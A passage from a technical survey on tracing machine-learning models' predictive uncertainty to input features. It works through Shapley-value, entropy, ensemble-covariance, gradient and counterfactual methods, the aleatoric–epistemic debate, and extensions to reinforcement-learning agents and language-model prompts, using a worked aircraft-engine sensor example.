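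Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, give an example in which information raises uncertainty. A friend tosses, with equal probability, either a fair coin or one that lands heads 99% of the time. If we don't know which coin it is, the entropy of the toss is 0.82 bits. If the friend reveals that it is the fair one, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Since information can make a correct prediction less certain, a sensor that raises the uncertainty may be working properly.

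Changing the dust reading to 0 would lower the stated variance to 1, while no change in the temperature reading would affect it.

A faulty sensor can make the monitor understate its uncertainty. If the exhaust sensor sticks at its average value, the monitor predicts the fleet average for every engine and still reports a variance of 5, when the true figure is 14. Its 95% intervals then contain about 76% of the lifetimes. The other calculations do not reveal this, because they all rely on the reading or the monitor's formula being correct. A range check would miss it too, since the stuck value is normal, so someone would have to notice that the reading never changes.

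| Effect on the variance of 5 | Exhaust temperature | Dust detector |
|---|---|---|
| Present reading, against the fleet average | 0 | +2 |
| Measurement noise | +0.24 | −0.4 if one reading in ten is wrong |
| Losing the sensor | +9 | −2 |
| Best alternative reading | 0 | −4 |
| Sensor stuck at 0 | Stated: 0; true: +9 | Stated: −4; true: 0 |

The −0.4 arises because a dust detector is wrong one time in ten, so a "dusty" reading leaves a 10% chance that the route is clean. The correct variance for that reading is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

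### What the loss of a sensor costs

The average change in variance can hide a sensor's importance, as the dust detector shows. Losing the detector lowers the stated variance by 2 on dusty routes and raises it by 2 on clean ones, so the average change is zero. But the monitor needs the detector to give narrow intervals on clean routes and wide ones on dusty routes. The entropy of the outcome does reflect this loss, rising by an average of 0.17 bits without the detector.

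A method also has to define what it means not to know a reading. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two definitions. The first computes the uncertainty with every sensor working and averages it over the values that the unknown sensor might have had. The second computes the uncertainty of a prediction made without the reading. If only the dust reading is known, the first gives a variance of 5 and the second gives 14. The difference of 9 is the variance that the temperature reading would have explained. For entropy, Watson and colleagues prove that the difference measures how much the missing features would have changed the prediction and is never negative.

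Koenen and colleagues choose the averaging definition because the alternative requires a separate predictive distribution for every subset of the sensors. A positive score from their method means that a feature makes this case more uncertain than the population average. Removing a sensor with a positive score would not necessarily improve the monitor, and the airline cannot assume that a sensor with a score of zero is safe to remove.

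### Duplicate and correlated sensors

If the engine had a second exhaust sensor whose readings were always identical to the first's, losing either one alone would leave the variance unchanged, but losing both would raise it by 9. An engineer who removed one sensor at a time and recorded the change would score both at zero and might conclude that neither is needed, even though together they are the most valuable instruments on the engine. Watson and colleagues prove more generally, for entropy, that a feature adds nothing to a set of others, at any reading, exactly when the outcome is independent of it once those others are known.

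Sensors are often strongly correlated, though rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose a turbine temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the exhaust temperature and no separate connection with remaining life. Losing the exhaust sensor then raises the variance by only 9 × (1 − 0.81) = 1.71, because the turbine sensor provides most of the same information. Losing the turbine sensor alone adds nothing, but losing both still adds 9. Since the individual increases don't sum to the increase for the pair, measuring how much a group of related sensors reduces uncertainty requires removing the whole group.

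Correlation between sensors also makes it harder to determine how a different reading would change the uncertainty. Raising the exhaust temperature while holding the turbine temperature fixed may create a combination that no engine has ever produced, and the monitor's predicted variance for it could take almost any value.

### Reliance is not physical cause

If two exhaust sensors give identical readings in the training data, a network can fit that data equally well by using either one or both. It could put all its weight on the first, half on each, or a weight of 3 on the first and −2 on the second. All three networks make the same predictions as long as the sensors agree. If each sensor then develops independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the noise adds 0.25 to the variance of the first network's prediction, 0.125 to the second's and 3.25 to the third's. How much a sensor's noise matters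 therefore depends on which weights the network happened to learn, as well as on the engine.

Even when the network clearly relies on a sensor, the quantity it measures may not cause the spread in lifetimes. Suppose dusty airports are also hot, and heat at take-off makes engines wear unevenly. The dust detector's reading still predicts the variance well. But if the airline fits a filter in front of the detector, the reading drops to 0 and the monitor predicts a variance of 1, while the true variance remains 5. Intervals labelled 95% would then contain only 62% of the lifetimes. If dust were the cause, the same filter would reduce the true variance to 1. The monitor's formula is identical in both cases, so analysing the monitor alone cannot show whether dust or heat is the cause.

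In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly each kind of uncertainty changes when one input changes slightly. In data from a power plant with gas and steam turbines, air temperature and pressure had the strongest effect on the aleatoric uncertainty of the electrical output, and they call these two inputs its main sources. Their explanation is that the output depends on complex combustion processes, which temperature and pressure influence but which the available inputs probably describe only partly. If so, measuring the combustion better might remove some of the uncertainty even if the weather stayed the same.

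Their other example is a model that predicts the decay of a naval gas turbine's compressor. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor were constant throughout the data, so the model learned that they had no influence on the prediction. Its epistemic uncertainty, however, was highly sensitive to both. Inlet conditions do affect a real turbine, and an unusually hot day would produce a reading outside the range of the data even if the sensor were working properly. Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers each input in isolation, so it would miss the importance of a group of correlated sensors.

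### How far to believe "irreducible"

The engineer can often do something about uncertainty that is labelled aleatoric, or irreducible, and critics of the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have given several reasons why. But if she reads in an explanation that dust adds 2 to the variance and that this contribution is aleatoric, she will probably conclude that she can do nothing about it.

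Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on which sensors are installed. Before the airline had an exhaust sensor, the variance on dusty routes was 14, all of it aleatoric, and records from a million more engines would not have reduced it. Installing the sensor reduced it by 9. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, explain that adding inputs generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data. In reliability engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, had already defined uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric if not. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, "aleatoric" then covers both uncertainty that one particular model cannot reduce and uncertainty that nobody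 could ever reduce.

Adding a sensor can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the total amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an abstract example that can be restated in terms of a gearbox warning light. On half of all gearboxes, the light comes on when the gear is cracked, and on the other half it comes on when the gear is sound. Nobody knows which wiring this gearbox has, and cracked and sound gears are equally common. Without the light, knowing the wiring would reveal nothing about the gear, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about its condition is all aleatoric. Seeing whether the light is on leaves that 1 bit unchanged, but learning the wiring would now remove it, so it is all epistemic.

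Young also proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its standard measure, mutual information. For example, a fleet may never have flown over desert, where wear depends on an unknown yes-or-no fact about the engine's coating. Mutual information counts this as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. By the usual definition, more training data should reduce it, but no number of records from the existing routes would, whereas data from one desert engine would resolve it. Young proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Young argues that defending the usual definition by saying "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other concedes the point, because the user then has to know which data.

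Entropy-based estimates can also count a lack of knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a model that has no information about whether an item belongs to a class and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The entropy measures classify 0.72 bits of its uncertainty as aleatoric and 0.28 bits as epistemic, although one would expect all of it to be epistemic. The aleatoric figure is an average over all the probabilities that remain plausible, so it partly reflects the model's lack of information.

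Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The images were no noisier in the small samples, but in three out of four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the amount of data grew. Evidently, more data could reduce part of the uncertainty that had been estimated as irreducible.

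Variance avoids some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance separately for each class and reports that this avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues identified. It does remove one of them, because shifting a range of equally likely probabilities doesn't change its variance. Moving the range from 30–70% to 45–85% raises the mutual information from 0.04 to 0.08 bits but leaves the variance at 0.013. However, a completely ignorant model still gets an epistemic variance of only 0.083 out of a total of 0.25, and the aleatoric term is still an average of what imperfect models predict.

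Evidence also suggests that the two estimates are hard to separate. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared twelve methods and found a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999 for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in every one. Some correlation is natural, because difficult cases may be both noisy and rare. But at 0.999 the two estimates rank the cases almost identically, so labeling one "aleatoric" and the other "epistemic" adds very little information.

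In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) would replace the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers use these two words for too many different quantities, such as the scatter in the data, the model's present uncertainty and the uncertainty it would have after unlimited training. To say how much uncertainty is reducible, one must specify how serious each error is, how the model learns and how new data will be gathered. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating how much a realistic amount would reduce uncertainty.

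Some researchers defend the division. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive the standard measures from the choice of loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Squared error leads to the variance split and logarithmic loss to the entropy split, so they regard disagreements between the measures as consequences of that choice, not as contradictions. Their derivation also produces a third term, the gap between the averaged model and the truth, which covers the mistakes that all the models share but can't be computed from the models alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of uncertainty matters in practice to someone who can delay a decision or gather more information, though it may not matter to someone who must decide at once. *probly* (2026) still describes the entropy split as standard practice, and the variance split as standard for predicting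 quantities.

The critics are right about the word "irreducible", but the distinction is still useful in a narrower form. The supplier should say that, with the present sensors, more records from the same kind of flights would probably not reduce the aleatoric part of the variance. The engineer can then still consider a new sensor, a different route or an inspection. The supplier can also test the claim by retraining the monitor on half the records. If the aleatoric estimate is clearly higher with less data, it probably still includes some uncertainty that more data could reduce.

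### Repair, replace, add or wait

A high uncertainty score is poor evidence that a sensor is faulty and needs repair. The dust detector has the highest score for its present reading, yet it works perfectly. A calibration test or a comparison with related sensors gives better evidence. If the reading is correct but outside the training range, repairing the sensor won't help, and the monitor needs training records from engines in those conditions.

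Replacing a working sensor with a more accurate one can remove only the noise the old one contributes. A perfect exhaust sensor would reduce the variance from 5.24 to 5 and narrow the 95% interval from ±4.49 to ±4.38 cycles, which is hardly worth the price. A spare is more useful, because without any exhaust sensor the interval would widen to ±7.33 cycles. The increase in uncertainty from losing a sensor is also the right figure for deciding whether an aircraft can fly with that sensor out of order, as long as the calculation accounts for which other sensors are working.

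To find out how much a new sensor would help, the airline would have to fit it to some engines, retrain the monitor and measure the improvement. Scores for the existing sensors can only suggest where to look. Depeweg and colleagues advise developers to look for unmeasured variables that interact with any input that strongly affects the aleatoric uncertainty. In the example, a new sensor could reduce the variance by at most 1 on clean routes but by up to 5 on dusty ones, so it might be sensible to try an instrument that measures the size of the dust particles.

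Waiting helps if time will remove the source of the uncertainty. Random sensor noise averages out, so taking four independent readings of the same temperature reduces the exhaust sensor's contribution from 0.24 to 0.06. If dust is the cause, an aircraft that leaves the dusty route next month may also become easier to predict. Otherwise the planner has to hedge, as Koenen and colleagues call it, for example by keeping a spare engine ready.

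## How uncertainty is traced to input features

Most methods for tracing uncertainty to features reuse techniques for explaining predictions but apply them to a measure of uncertainty, such as a predicted variance, an entropy or the disagreement among several models. The choice of measure determines which kind of uncertainty an explanation covers. It also changes the features' scores, so methods that all work correctly can give the dust detector from the two-sensor engine quite different scores.

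### Explaining a variance output

The most direct approach makes the variance an output of the network and then explains that output. Iversen and colleagues call this variance feature attribution. It has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict remaining life by minimising the squared error.
2. Give the last layer a second output, for the variance, with random starting weights. Continue training with the variance penalty from the first section, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².
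3. Apply an ordinary attribution method to the variance output.

An airline that already has a trained network can start at step 2. Without one, skipping step 1 is riskier, because training with the full penalty from the start can be unstable. The formula suggests one reason. Suppose an untrained network is wrong by 20 cycles. A stated variance of 400 minimises the penalty for that error, but it also makes the gradient that corrects the prediction 400 times smaller than with squared error. Training can then stall with large variances and poor predictions.

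Iversen and colleagues tried three attribution methods in step 3. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some of the readings with values from other cases and recording how the output changes. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input x⁰ to the actual input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IG_j = (x_j − x⁰_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂x_j dα

Here F is the output to explain, and the scores sum to F(x) − F(x⁰). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share according to its contribution.

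The choice of baseline can change a feature's integrated-gradients score. In the two-sensor example, the variance is 1 + 4·X2, so its slope with respect to dust is 4 everywhere. If the baseline is a clean route, the dust reading gets a score of 4. If the baseline is halfway between clean and dusty, the score is 2. Both scores are correct because each measures the change in variance from a different baseline.

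The method also needs a distribution whose variance can change independently of its mean, such as a bell curve. In a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, the variance equals the mean, so explaining the variance would only repeat the explanation of the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, Iversen and colleagues suggest explaining the entropy instead. They also describe work by Mehdiyev and colleagues that explains the width of a prediction interval. This is useful when a model gives only intervals.

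Variance feature attribution covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A network may predict a small variance for an engine unlike any in its training data, and the attribution scores would then faithfully explain a variance that is much too small.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and a value function v(S) gives the payoff when only the readings in the set S are available. For feature j out of d features, the Shapley value is

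φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The second bracket is the change in payoff when j joins the features in S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before j.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the payoff among features that meets all four of these conditions: the scores sum to the total change in payoff; interchangeable features get equal scores; a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero; and if the payoff is a sum of two parts, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two parts.

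For the engine on the dusty route, the value function can be the variance. The table lists the variance under both definitions of a missing reading from the previous section.

| Available readings | Average of the full monitor's variance | Variance of a prediction without the missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 |
| Temperature only | 3 | 3 |
| Dust only | 5 | 14 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Based on the averages, adding temperature never changes the variance, so its score is 0. Adding dust raises the variance from 3 to 5 in both orders, so its score is +2. The scores sum to 2, the difference between this engine's variance and the fleet average.

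In the last column, dust still gets +2, but temperature gets −9 because its reading lowers the variance by 9 whether it is added first or second. The scores sum to −7, which is the variance with both readings (5) minus the variance with neither (12). A supplier could correctly report either that temperature has no effect on the uncertainty or that it reduces the uncertainty more than anything else, so the engineer needs to know which payoff the supplier used.

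When features interact, the order in which their readings are added matters. Suppose the variance is normally 1, and dust adds 4 to it only on hot days. Half the days are hot, half are dusty, and heat and dust are independent. For a hot, dusty day, the average variance is 2 with neither reading, 3 with either one, and 5 with both. The first reading added raises the average by 1 and the second by 2, so each reading is credited with 1.5, its average over the two orders.

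When sensors are correlated, the scores depend on which values replace a missing reading. Suppose this engine's exhaust temperature implies an 80% chance of a dusty route. If the method respects this correlation, the average variance given temperature alone is 4.2. Temperature then gets a score of 0.6 and dust 1.4, although the monitor's variance formula does not contain temperature. If the method draws dust readings independently of temperature, the scores stay at 0 and 2. Independent draws describe the formula more directly, but they can create combinations of readings that no engine produces. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user and warn against relying on scores that come from such combinations.

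Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and the 360 features in Sharma's network have about 10¹⁰⁸. Most software therefore samples the subsets. Watson and colleagues calculate that with 40 features, just over 0.1% of the subsets carry half the total weight. Each subset size has the same total weight, but there are few very small or very large subsets, so each of these carries more weight and it is more efficient to start with them. Reaching 90% of the weight would still require more than half of the subsets.

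### InfoSHAP: entropy as the payoff

Watson and colleagues use entropy as the payoff, in a method known as InfoSHAP. Their value function for the experiments is

v(S) = E[ H(Y | X) | X_S = x_S ]

The value of a set S of sensor readings is the entropy of the full model's prediction, averaged over the possible values of the readings outside S. The sensors' scores sum to the entropy for this case minus the average entropy over all cases. For a bell curve with variance σ², entropy equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is 2.05 bits on a clean route and 3.21 bits on a dusty one. The average is 2.63 bits, so the dust detector's score is +0.58 bits on a dusty route and −0.58 bits on a clean one. Temperature again scores zero.

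For classification, InfoSHAP can explain an ensemble's total entropy or only its aleatoric or epistemic part. Because the Shapley value of a sum equals the sum of the Shapley values, each feature's aleatoric and epistemic scores add up to its total score. The features can also be words. Watson and colleagues trace a classifier's uncertainty about one film review to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

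For quantities such as remaining life, InfoSHAP uses two models. One predicts the life, and the other predicts the logarithm of the first model's squared error. The second model's Shapley values attribute this predicted error to the input features. The method works with decision trees and other models that have no variance output. If the first model overfits its training engines, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new engines, so the second model should be trained on engines held out from the first model's training.

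Because the scores add up on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the variance by a factor. In the two-sensor example, dust adds 0.80 to the natural logarithm of the variance, so the variance is e^0.80, or 2.24, times its geometric average over the fleet. If the errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm of a squared error is on average 1.27 lower than the logarithm of the variance. This gap would matter for a prediction interval, but it is the same for every engine, so it cancels out of the scores.

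A sensor can score zero here even when the prediction depends on it. Watson and colleagues' proof about independence, described in the previous section, does not apply to the averaged entropy they use in their experiments. For example, exhaust temperature scores zero for every engine, yet it is the only input the monitor uses to estimate the expected remaining life.

The same caution applies to Watson and colleagues' test for unimportant features. They use conformal prediction to calculate a range that contains a feature's score for a new case with, for example, at least 90% probability. A narrow range around zero, which exhaust temperature would have, suggests that the feature might be unnecessary, though they acknowledge that it isn't sufficient evidence.

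### Forecasts with several steps

Some monitors forecast a whole series, such as the wear on each of the next ten flights. Koenen and colleagues extend InfoSHAP to such forecasts with three payoffs:

- Level 1 is the entropy of each step separately.
- Level 2 is the entropy of each step given the outcomes of all earlier steps.
- Level 3 is the joint entropy of the whole series.

A feature's Level 2 scores sum to its Level 3 score because of the chain rule of entropy. Subtracting the Level 3 score from the sum of the feature's Level 1 scores gives its effect on the dependence between the steps, which Koenen and colleagues call the cross-component term.

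Suppose a monitor forecasts an engine's wear on each of its next two flights, and each forecast is a bell curve with a variance of 1. Wear on the two flights has a correlation of 0.9 if they use the same route and is uncorrelated otherwise. Half of all engines stay on one route, and one feature records whether this engine does.

At Level 1, this feature always scores zero, because each flight has a variance of 1 whether or not the two share a route. At Level 2, it has an effect because, on a shared route, wear on the first flight predicts wear on the second well, reducing the second's remaining variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This lowers the second flight's entropy by 1.20 bits compared with separate routes, and by 0.60 bits compared with the average. For an engine that stays on one route, the feature therefore scores −0.60 at Level 3, and its cross-component term is +0.60.

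Sharing a route lowers the joint entropy but almost doubles the variance of the total wear, from 2 on separate routes to 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. If a planner uses total wear to decide when the engine must come off, the supplier should explain the variance of the total, because a negative Level 3 score would be falsely reassuring.

The way to reveal such features is to change the payoff to a single number that includes the dependence between outputs, as Levels 2 and 3 do. Applying the standard method more carefully to each step would not reveal them. Koenen and colleagues cite a proof by Biccari and colleagues that any attribution for several outputs must treat each output separately if it keeps the classical Shapley conditions.

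Koenen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial four-step forecast in which one feature affected only the correlation between steps. In one case, where the correlation was about 0.92, that feature scored zero at Level 1 but had the largest negative scores at Level 2. They also applied the method to a model of bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast but made the blocks much more dependent on one another.

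If the forecast is a multivariate normal distribution, these scores can be calculated exactly from the predicted variances and correlations. Other models may provide only simulated series, which makes the entropies harder to estimate. For Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model, two estimators gave substantially different shares for the dependence between steps. The hierarchy can explain aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately only if the forecasting model already separates them.

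### Ensemble disagreement as a covariance

An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is the variance of its models' predictions. To explain it, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, first attribute each model's prediction to the features in the ordinary way. They then calculate how those scores vary together across the models:

R_jk = Cov_m( E_j(y_m), E_k(y_m) )

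Here E_j(y_m) is the score of feature j for the prediction of model m. The result is a matrix with one entry for each pair of features, because variance involves squaring and the square of a sum contains products of its terms: (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

The three models from the first section predicted 10, 12 and 14 cycles. Suppose LRP divides these predictions between exhaust temperature and core speed as 4 + 6, 7 + 5 and 10 + 4. The temperature scores then have a variance of 6 and the speed scores 0.67, and the covariance between them is −2.

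| | Exhaust temperature | Core speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Exhaust temperature** | 6 | −2 |
| **Core speed** | −2 | 0.67 |

The four entries sum to 2.67, which equals the variance of the three predictions. The models' attributions differ most for temperature. Models that attribute more of the predicted life to temperature attribute less to core speed, so these differences partly cancel out.

An engineer can get one score per feature in two ways. Keeping only the diagonal gives temperature a score of 6 and core speed 0.67. Adding up each row gives temperature 4 and core speed −1.33, so core speed appears to reduce the uncertainty. The row sums account for the whole variance, while the diagonal measures only how much the models disagree about each feature separately and can never be negative. The diagonal did better in most of Bley and colleagues' tests. They suggest this is because interactions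 are hard to assign to single features and hold only close to the case being explained.

The entries sum to the variance only if each model's scores sum to its prediction. Standard Shapley values sum to the difference between a model's prediction and that model's average prediction, so the matrix would explain how much those differences vary. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its reading, so a feature that reads zero also gets no score, however much the models disagree about its weight. Developers often rescale readings so that the average is zero, so a sensor stuck at its average would get no score. In one application, Bley and colleagues avoided this by feeding each reading x to the network as 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which cannot all be zero.

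The covariance method can show what is missing from the training data. Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble to classify faces after removing every picture of someone wearing glasses. When they showed it faces with glasses, the explanations attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. That share fell after they trained it further on the missing pictures. An airline could use the same approach to decide which flight records to collect.

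Their other example concerns German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. The matrix had large entries for pairs of high renewable production and low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty, and over the whole month the uncertainty was higher when the difference was small. A list of single-feature scores would not have shown the pairing. However, the researchers treated disagreement among the models as a measure of price volatility. Models can agree closely that a market is volatile, or disagree about a calm one because their training data included few similar days. The example is therefore better evidence about what drives the models' disagreement than about what drives price volatility.

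The method also has the weaknesses of ensembles. Young proves for two idealised training regimes that the training procedure, rather than the epistemic uncertainty, controls how much the models disagree. In one of them, disagreement grows with the square of the size of the random starting weights. Doubling their size would quadruple every entry in the matrix, even though the models would have learned nothing different from the data. This would change the amounts attributed to the features but not their ranking. Ordinary ensembles lie between Young's two regimes, so even the ranking may depend partly on how the developers trained the models.

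### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly. Depeweg and colleagues, whose results for the power plant and the naval turbine appeared in the previous section, use it to calculate the sensitivity of each kind of uncertainty to feature j:

I_j = (1/N) Σ_n | ∂σ(x_n) / ∂x_j |

Here σ is the epistemic or aleatoric standard deviation, and the sum runs over N test cases. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, is used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It has an extra random input that represents unmeasured influences. For each test case, the method draws 200 sets of weights and, for each set, 200 values of the random input, so the network runs 40,000 times. Variation in the output between sets of weights is epistemic, and variation within a set is aleatoric.

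These sensitivities do not divide the uncertainty among the features. If the dust reading in the two-sensor example could vary continuously, the standard deviation would be √(1 + 4·X2). Its slope on a dusty route (X2 = 1) is 0.89, but going from X2 = 0 to X2 = 1 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2.24. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, which shows whether a higher reading increases or decreases the uncertainty.

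The slope of the uncertainty can even be zero where the uncertainty is greatest. In an artificial example from Depeweg and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of 3·|cos(x₂/2)|, which peaks when x₂ is zero. The slope is zero at the peak, so a gradient for that case alone would give x₂ no importance. Averaging over many cases solves the problem for the model as a whole, and the method correctly identifies x₂ as the source of the noise, but averaging would not help an engineer examining one particular engine.

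Wang, Joshi and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, present a method for image classifiers that does divide up the uncertainty. Their UA-Backprop works backwards through an ensemble in three steps:

1. Divide the entropy among the classes. With ḡ_i as the average probability of class i, its share of the total is −ḡ_i log ḡ_i. Its aleatoric share is the average of −g_i log g_i over the models, and the difference between the two is its epistemic share.
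2. Pass each share back to the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The coefficients for each share sum to 1, so none of the uncertainty disappears.
3. Use an existing gradient method to find the pixels that affect each logit, and divide the logit's share among them.

For step 1, suppose one model gives a 90% probability that an engine is faulty and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Because the example is symmetrical, "faulty" and "sound" each account for half of that uncertainty.

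The pixel scores sum to the chosen uncertainty, and computing them takes one backward pass through the ensemble, whereas methods that repeatedly alter the input may need thousands of runs. But Wang and colleagues require every score to be positive, because they look for imperfections in the image that cause uncertainty. The method therefore cannot show that a feature makes a prediction more certain, as the dust detector does on a clean route. Its final step also uses an exponential normalisation, which gives at least a small positive score even to a pixel the network does not use. Ordinary Shapley values handle both cases better but need much more computation.

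### Searching for a more certain input

Counterfactual methods look for a similar input that would have made the model more certain. In *Getting a CLUE* (2020), Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) lists among the first methods for explaining predictive uncertainty. In simplified form, CLUE solves

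z* = argmin_z [ U(g(z)) + dist(g(z), x₀) ]

where x₀ is the uncertain input, U is the model's uncertainty and g is the decoder of a generative model. The generative model has learned to compress realistic inputs into short codes z and to turn codes back into inputs. CLUE starts from the code for x₀ and adjusts it step by step until it finds the best compromise between low uncertainty and a small change. Searching among codes makes unrealistic inputs less likely. If CLUE adjusted the readings directly, it might find an adversarial example that makes the network certain for no good reason.

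In the two-sensor example, suppose U is the variance and each unit of change in a reading adds a penalty of 1. Leaving the input alone gives a variance of 5 and no penalty, for a total of 5. Changing the dust reading from 1 to 0 gives a variance of 1 and a penalty of 1, for a total of 2, so this is the better choice. The resulting explanation, that the monitor would be more certain on a clean route, is easy to understand. U can measure either kind of uncertainty if the model supplies it.

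Turning the answer into feature scores is harder. A common method scores each feature by the size of its change. Suppose dusty flights also run 2 units hotter, and the generative model has learned this. The nearest realistic clean flight then has 1 unit less dust and is 2 units cooler. Its total is 1 + 3 = 4, still better than 5, so temperature would score twice as high as dust despite having no effect on the variance. The scores show how to reach a realistic, more certain input, and some changes may only keep it realistic.

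An uncertain input may also have several good explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) searches within a fixed distance of the original code and returns a varied set of them. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that learns a change for a whole group of uncertain inputs, so each one doesn't need a new search. All these versions need a generative model of the inputs, and a poor model can distort the explanation. CLUE is also of little use when a prediction is already certain, because there is hardly any uncertainty to remove.

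Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, combine this search with integrated gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients often uses a black image as its baseline, so black pixels get no score, and the straight path to the real image passes through blends that look like nothing in the training data. Perez and colleagues instead search for a similar, realistic image that the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty. They draw a straight line between the codes of the two images, decode the points along it, and add up each pixel's effect on the entropy H:

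A_j = ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂x_j) (dx_j/dα) dα

A short extra path corrects for small errors in the generative model's reproduction of the original image. Since the entropy starts near zero, the scores sum to almost all of the entropy of the original prediction. For example, if a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, the baseline would be a clear version of the predicted digit, and the scores would show which strokes make the original ambiguous.

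The method would need adjusting for an engine monitor. The two-sensor engine has a variance of 1 even on a clean route, so no baseline has zero uncertainty, and the scores could explain at most 4 of the variance of 5. Perez and colleagues also point out that their counterfactuals are unrelated to causal inference.

Two correct methods can easily give different scores because there are so many possible targets and baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they share the same value function, baseline, path and way of altering the inputs. If a supplier changes from integrated gradients with a clean-route baseline to Shapley values, the dust score falls from 4 to 2, although neither the engine nor the monitor has changed.

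### Agents and prompts

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to systems that act and to language models. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, explain the uncertainty of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward, or return. They calculate what would happen if the agent could see only some of the features and divide the variance of the return:

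Var(G | o_C, a) = Var(Q(O, a) | o_C) + E[ Var(G | O, a) | o_C ]

G is the return after action a, o_C is the visible part of the observation O, and Q is the expected return given the full observation. The first term on the right is observational uncertainty, which comes from the hidden features. The second is inherent uncertainty, which remains even when every feature is visible, for example because an opponent plays at random. Shapley values then divide each term among the features.

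This split also reconciles the two sets of scores for the two-sensor engine. If temperature is hidden on a dusty route, the variance of 14 is 9 observational and 5 inherent. Revealing the temperature removes only the observational 9, while dust adds 2 to the inherent part only. Reporting both parts would give an engineer more information than either set of scores alone.

Farhadyar and colleagues also explain how uncertain the agent is about the hidden features. In Minesweeper, for example, many arrangements of mines may remain possible even if they all lead to the same expected return. A single network, trained with random features hidden, chooses the actions and supplies the values for the explanations, so the explanations do not depend on a separate model that imitates the agent. The experiments used only tic-tac-toe and 4 × 4 Minesweeper, where exact Shapley values are available for comparison.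 The method does not cover epistemic uncertainty.

For language models, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, trace uncertainty to ambiguous phrases in a prompt. In their example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. Their method, ShaQ, treats each ambiguous phrase as a player, with the value function

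v(A) = I(Y; C_A | x)

This is the mutual information between the answer Y and the clarifications C_A of the phrases in A, given the prompt x. It measures how much the answer's entropy would fall on average if the user clarified those phrases.

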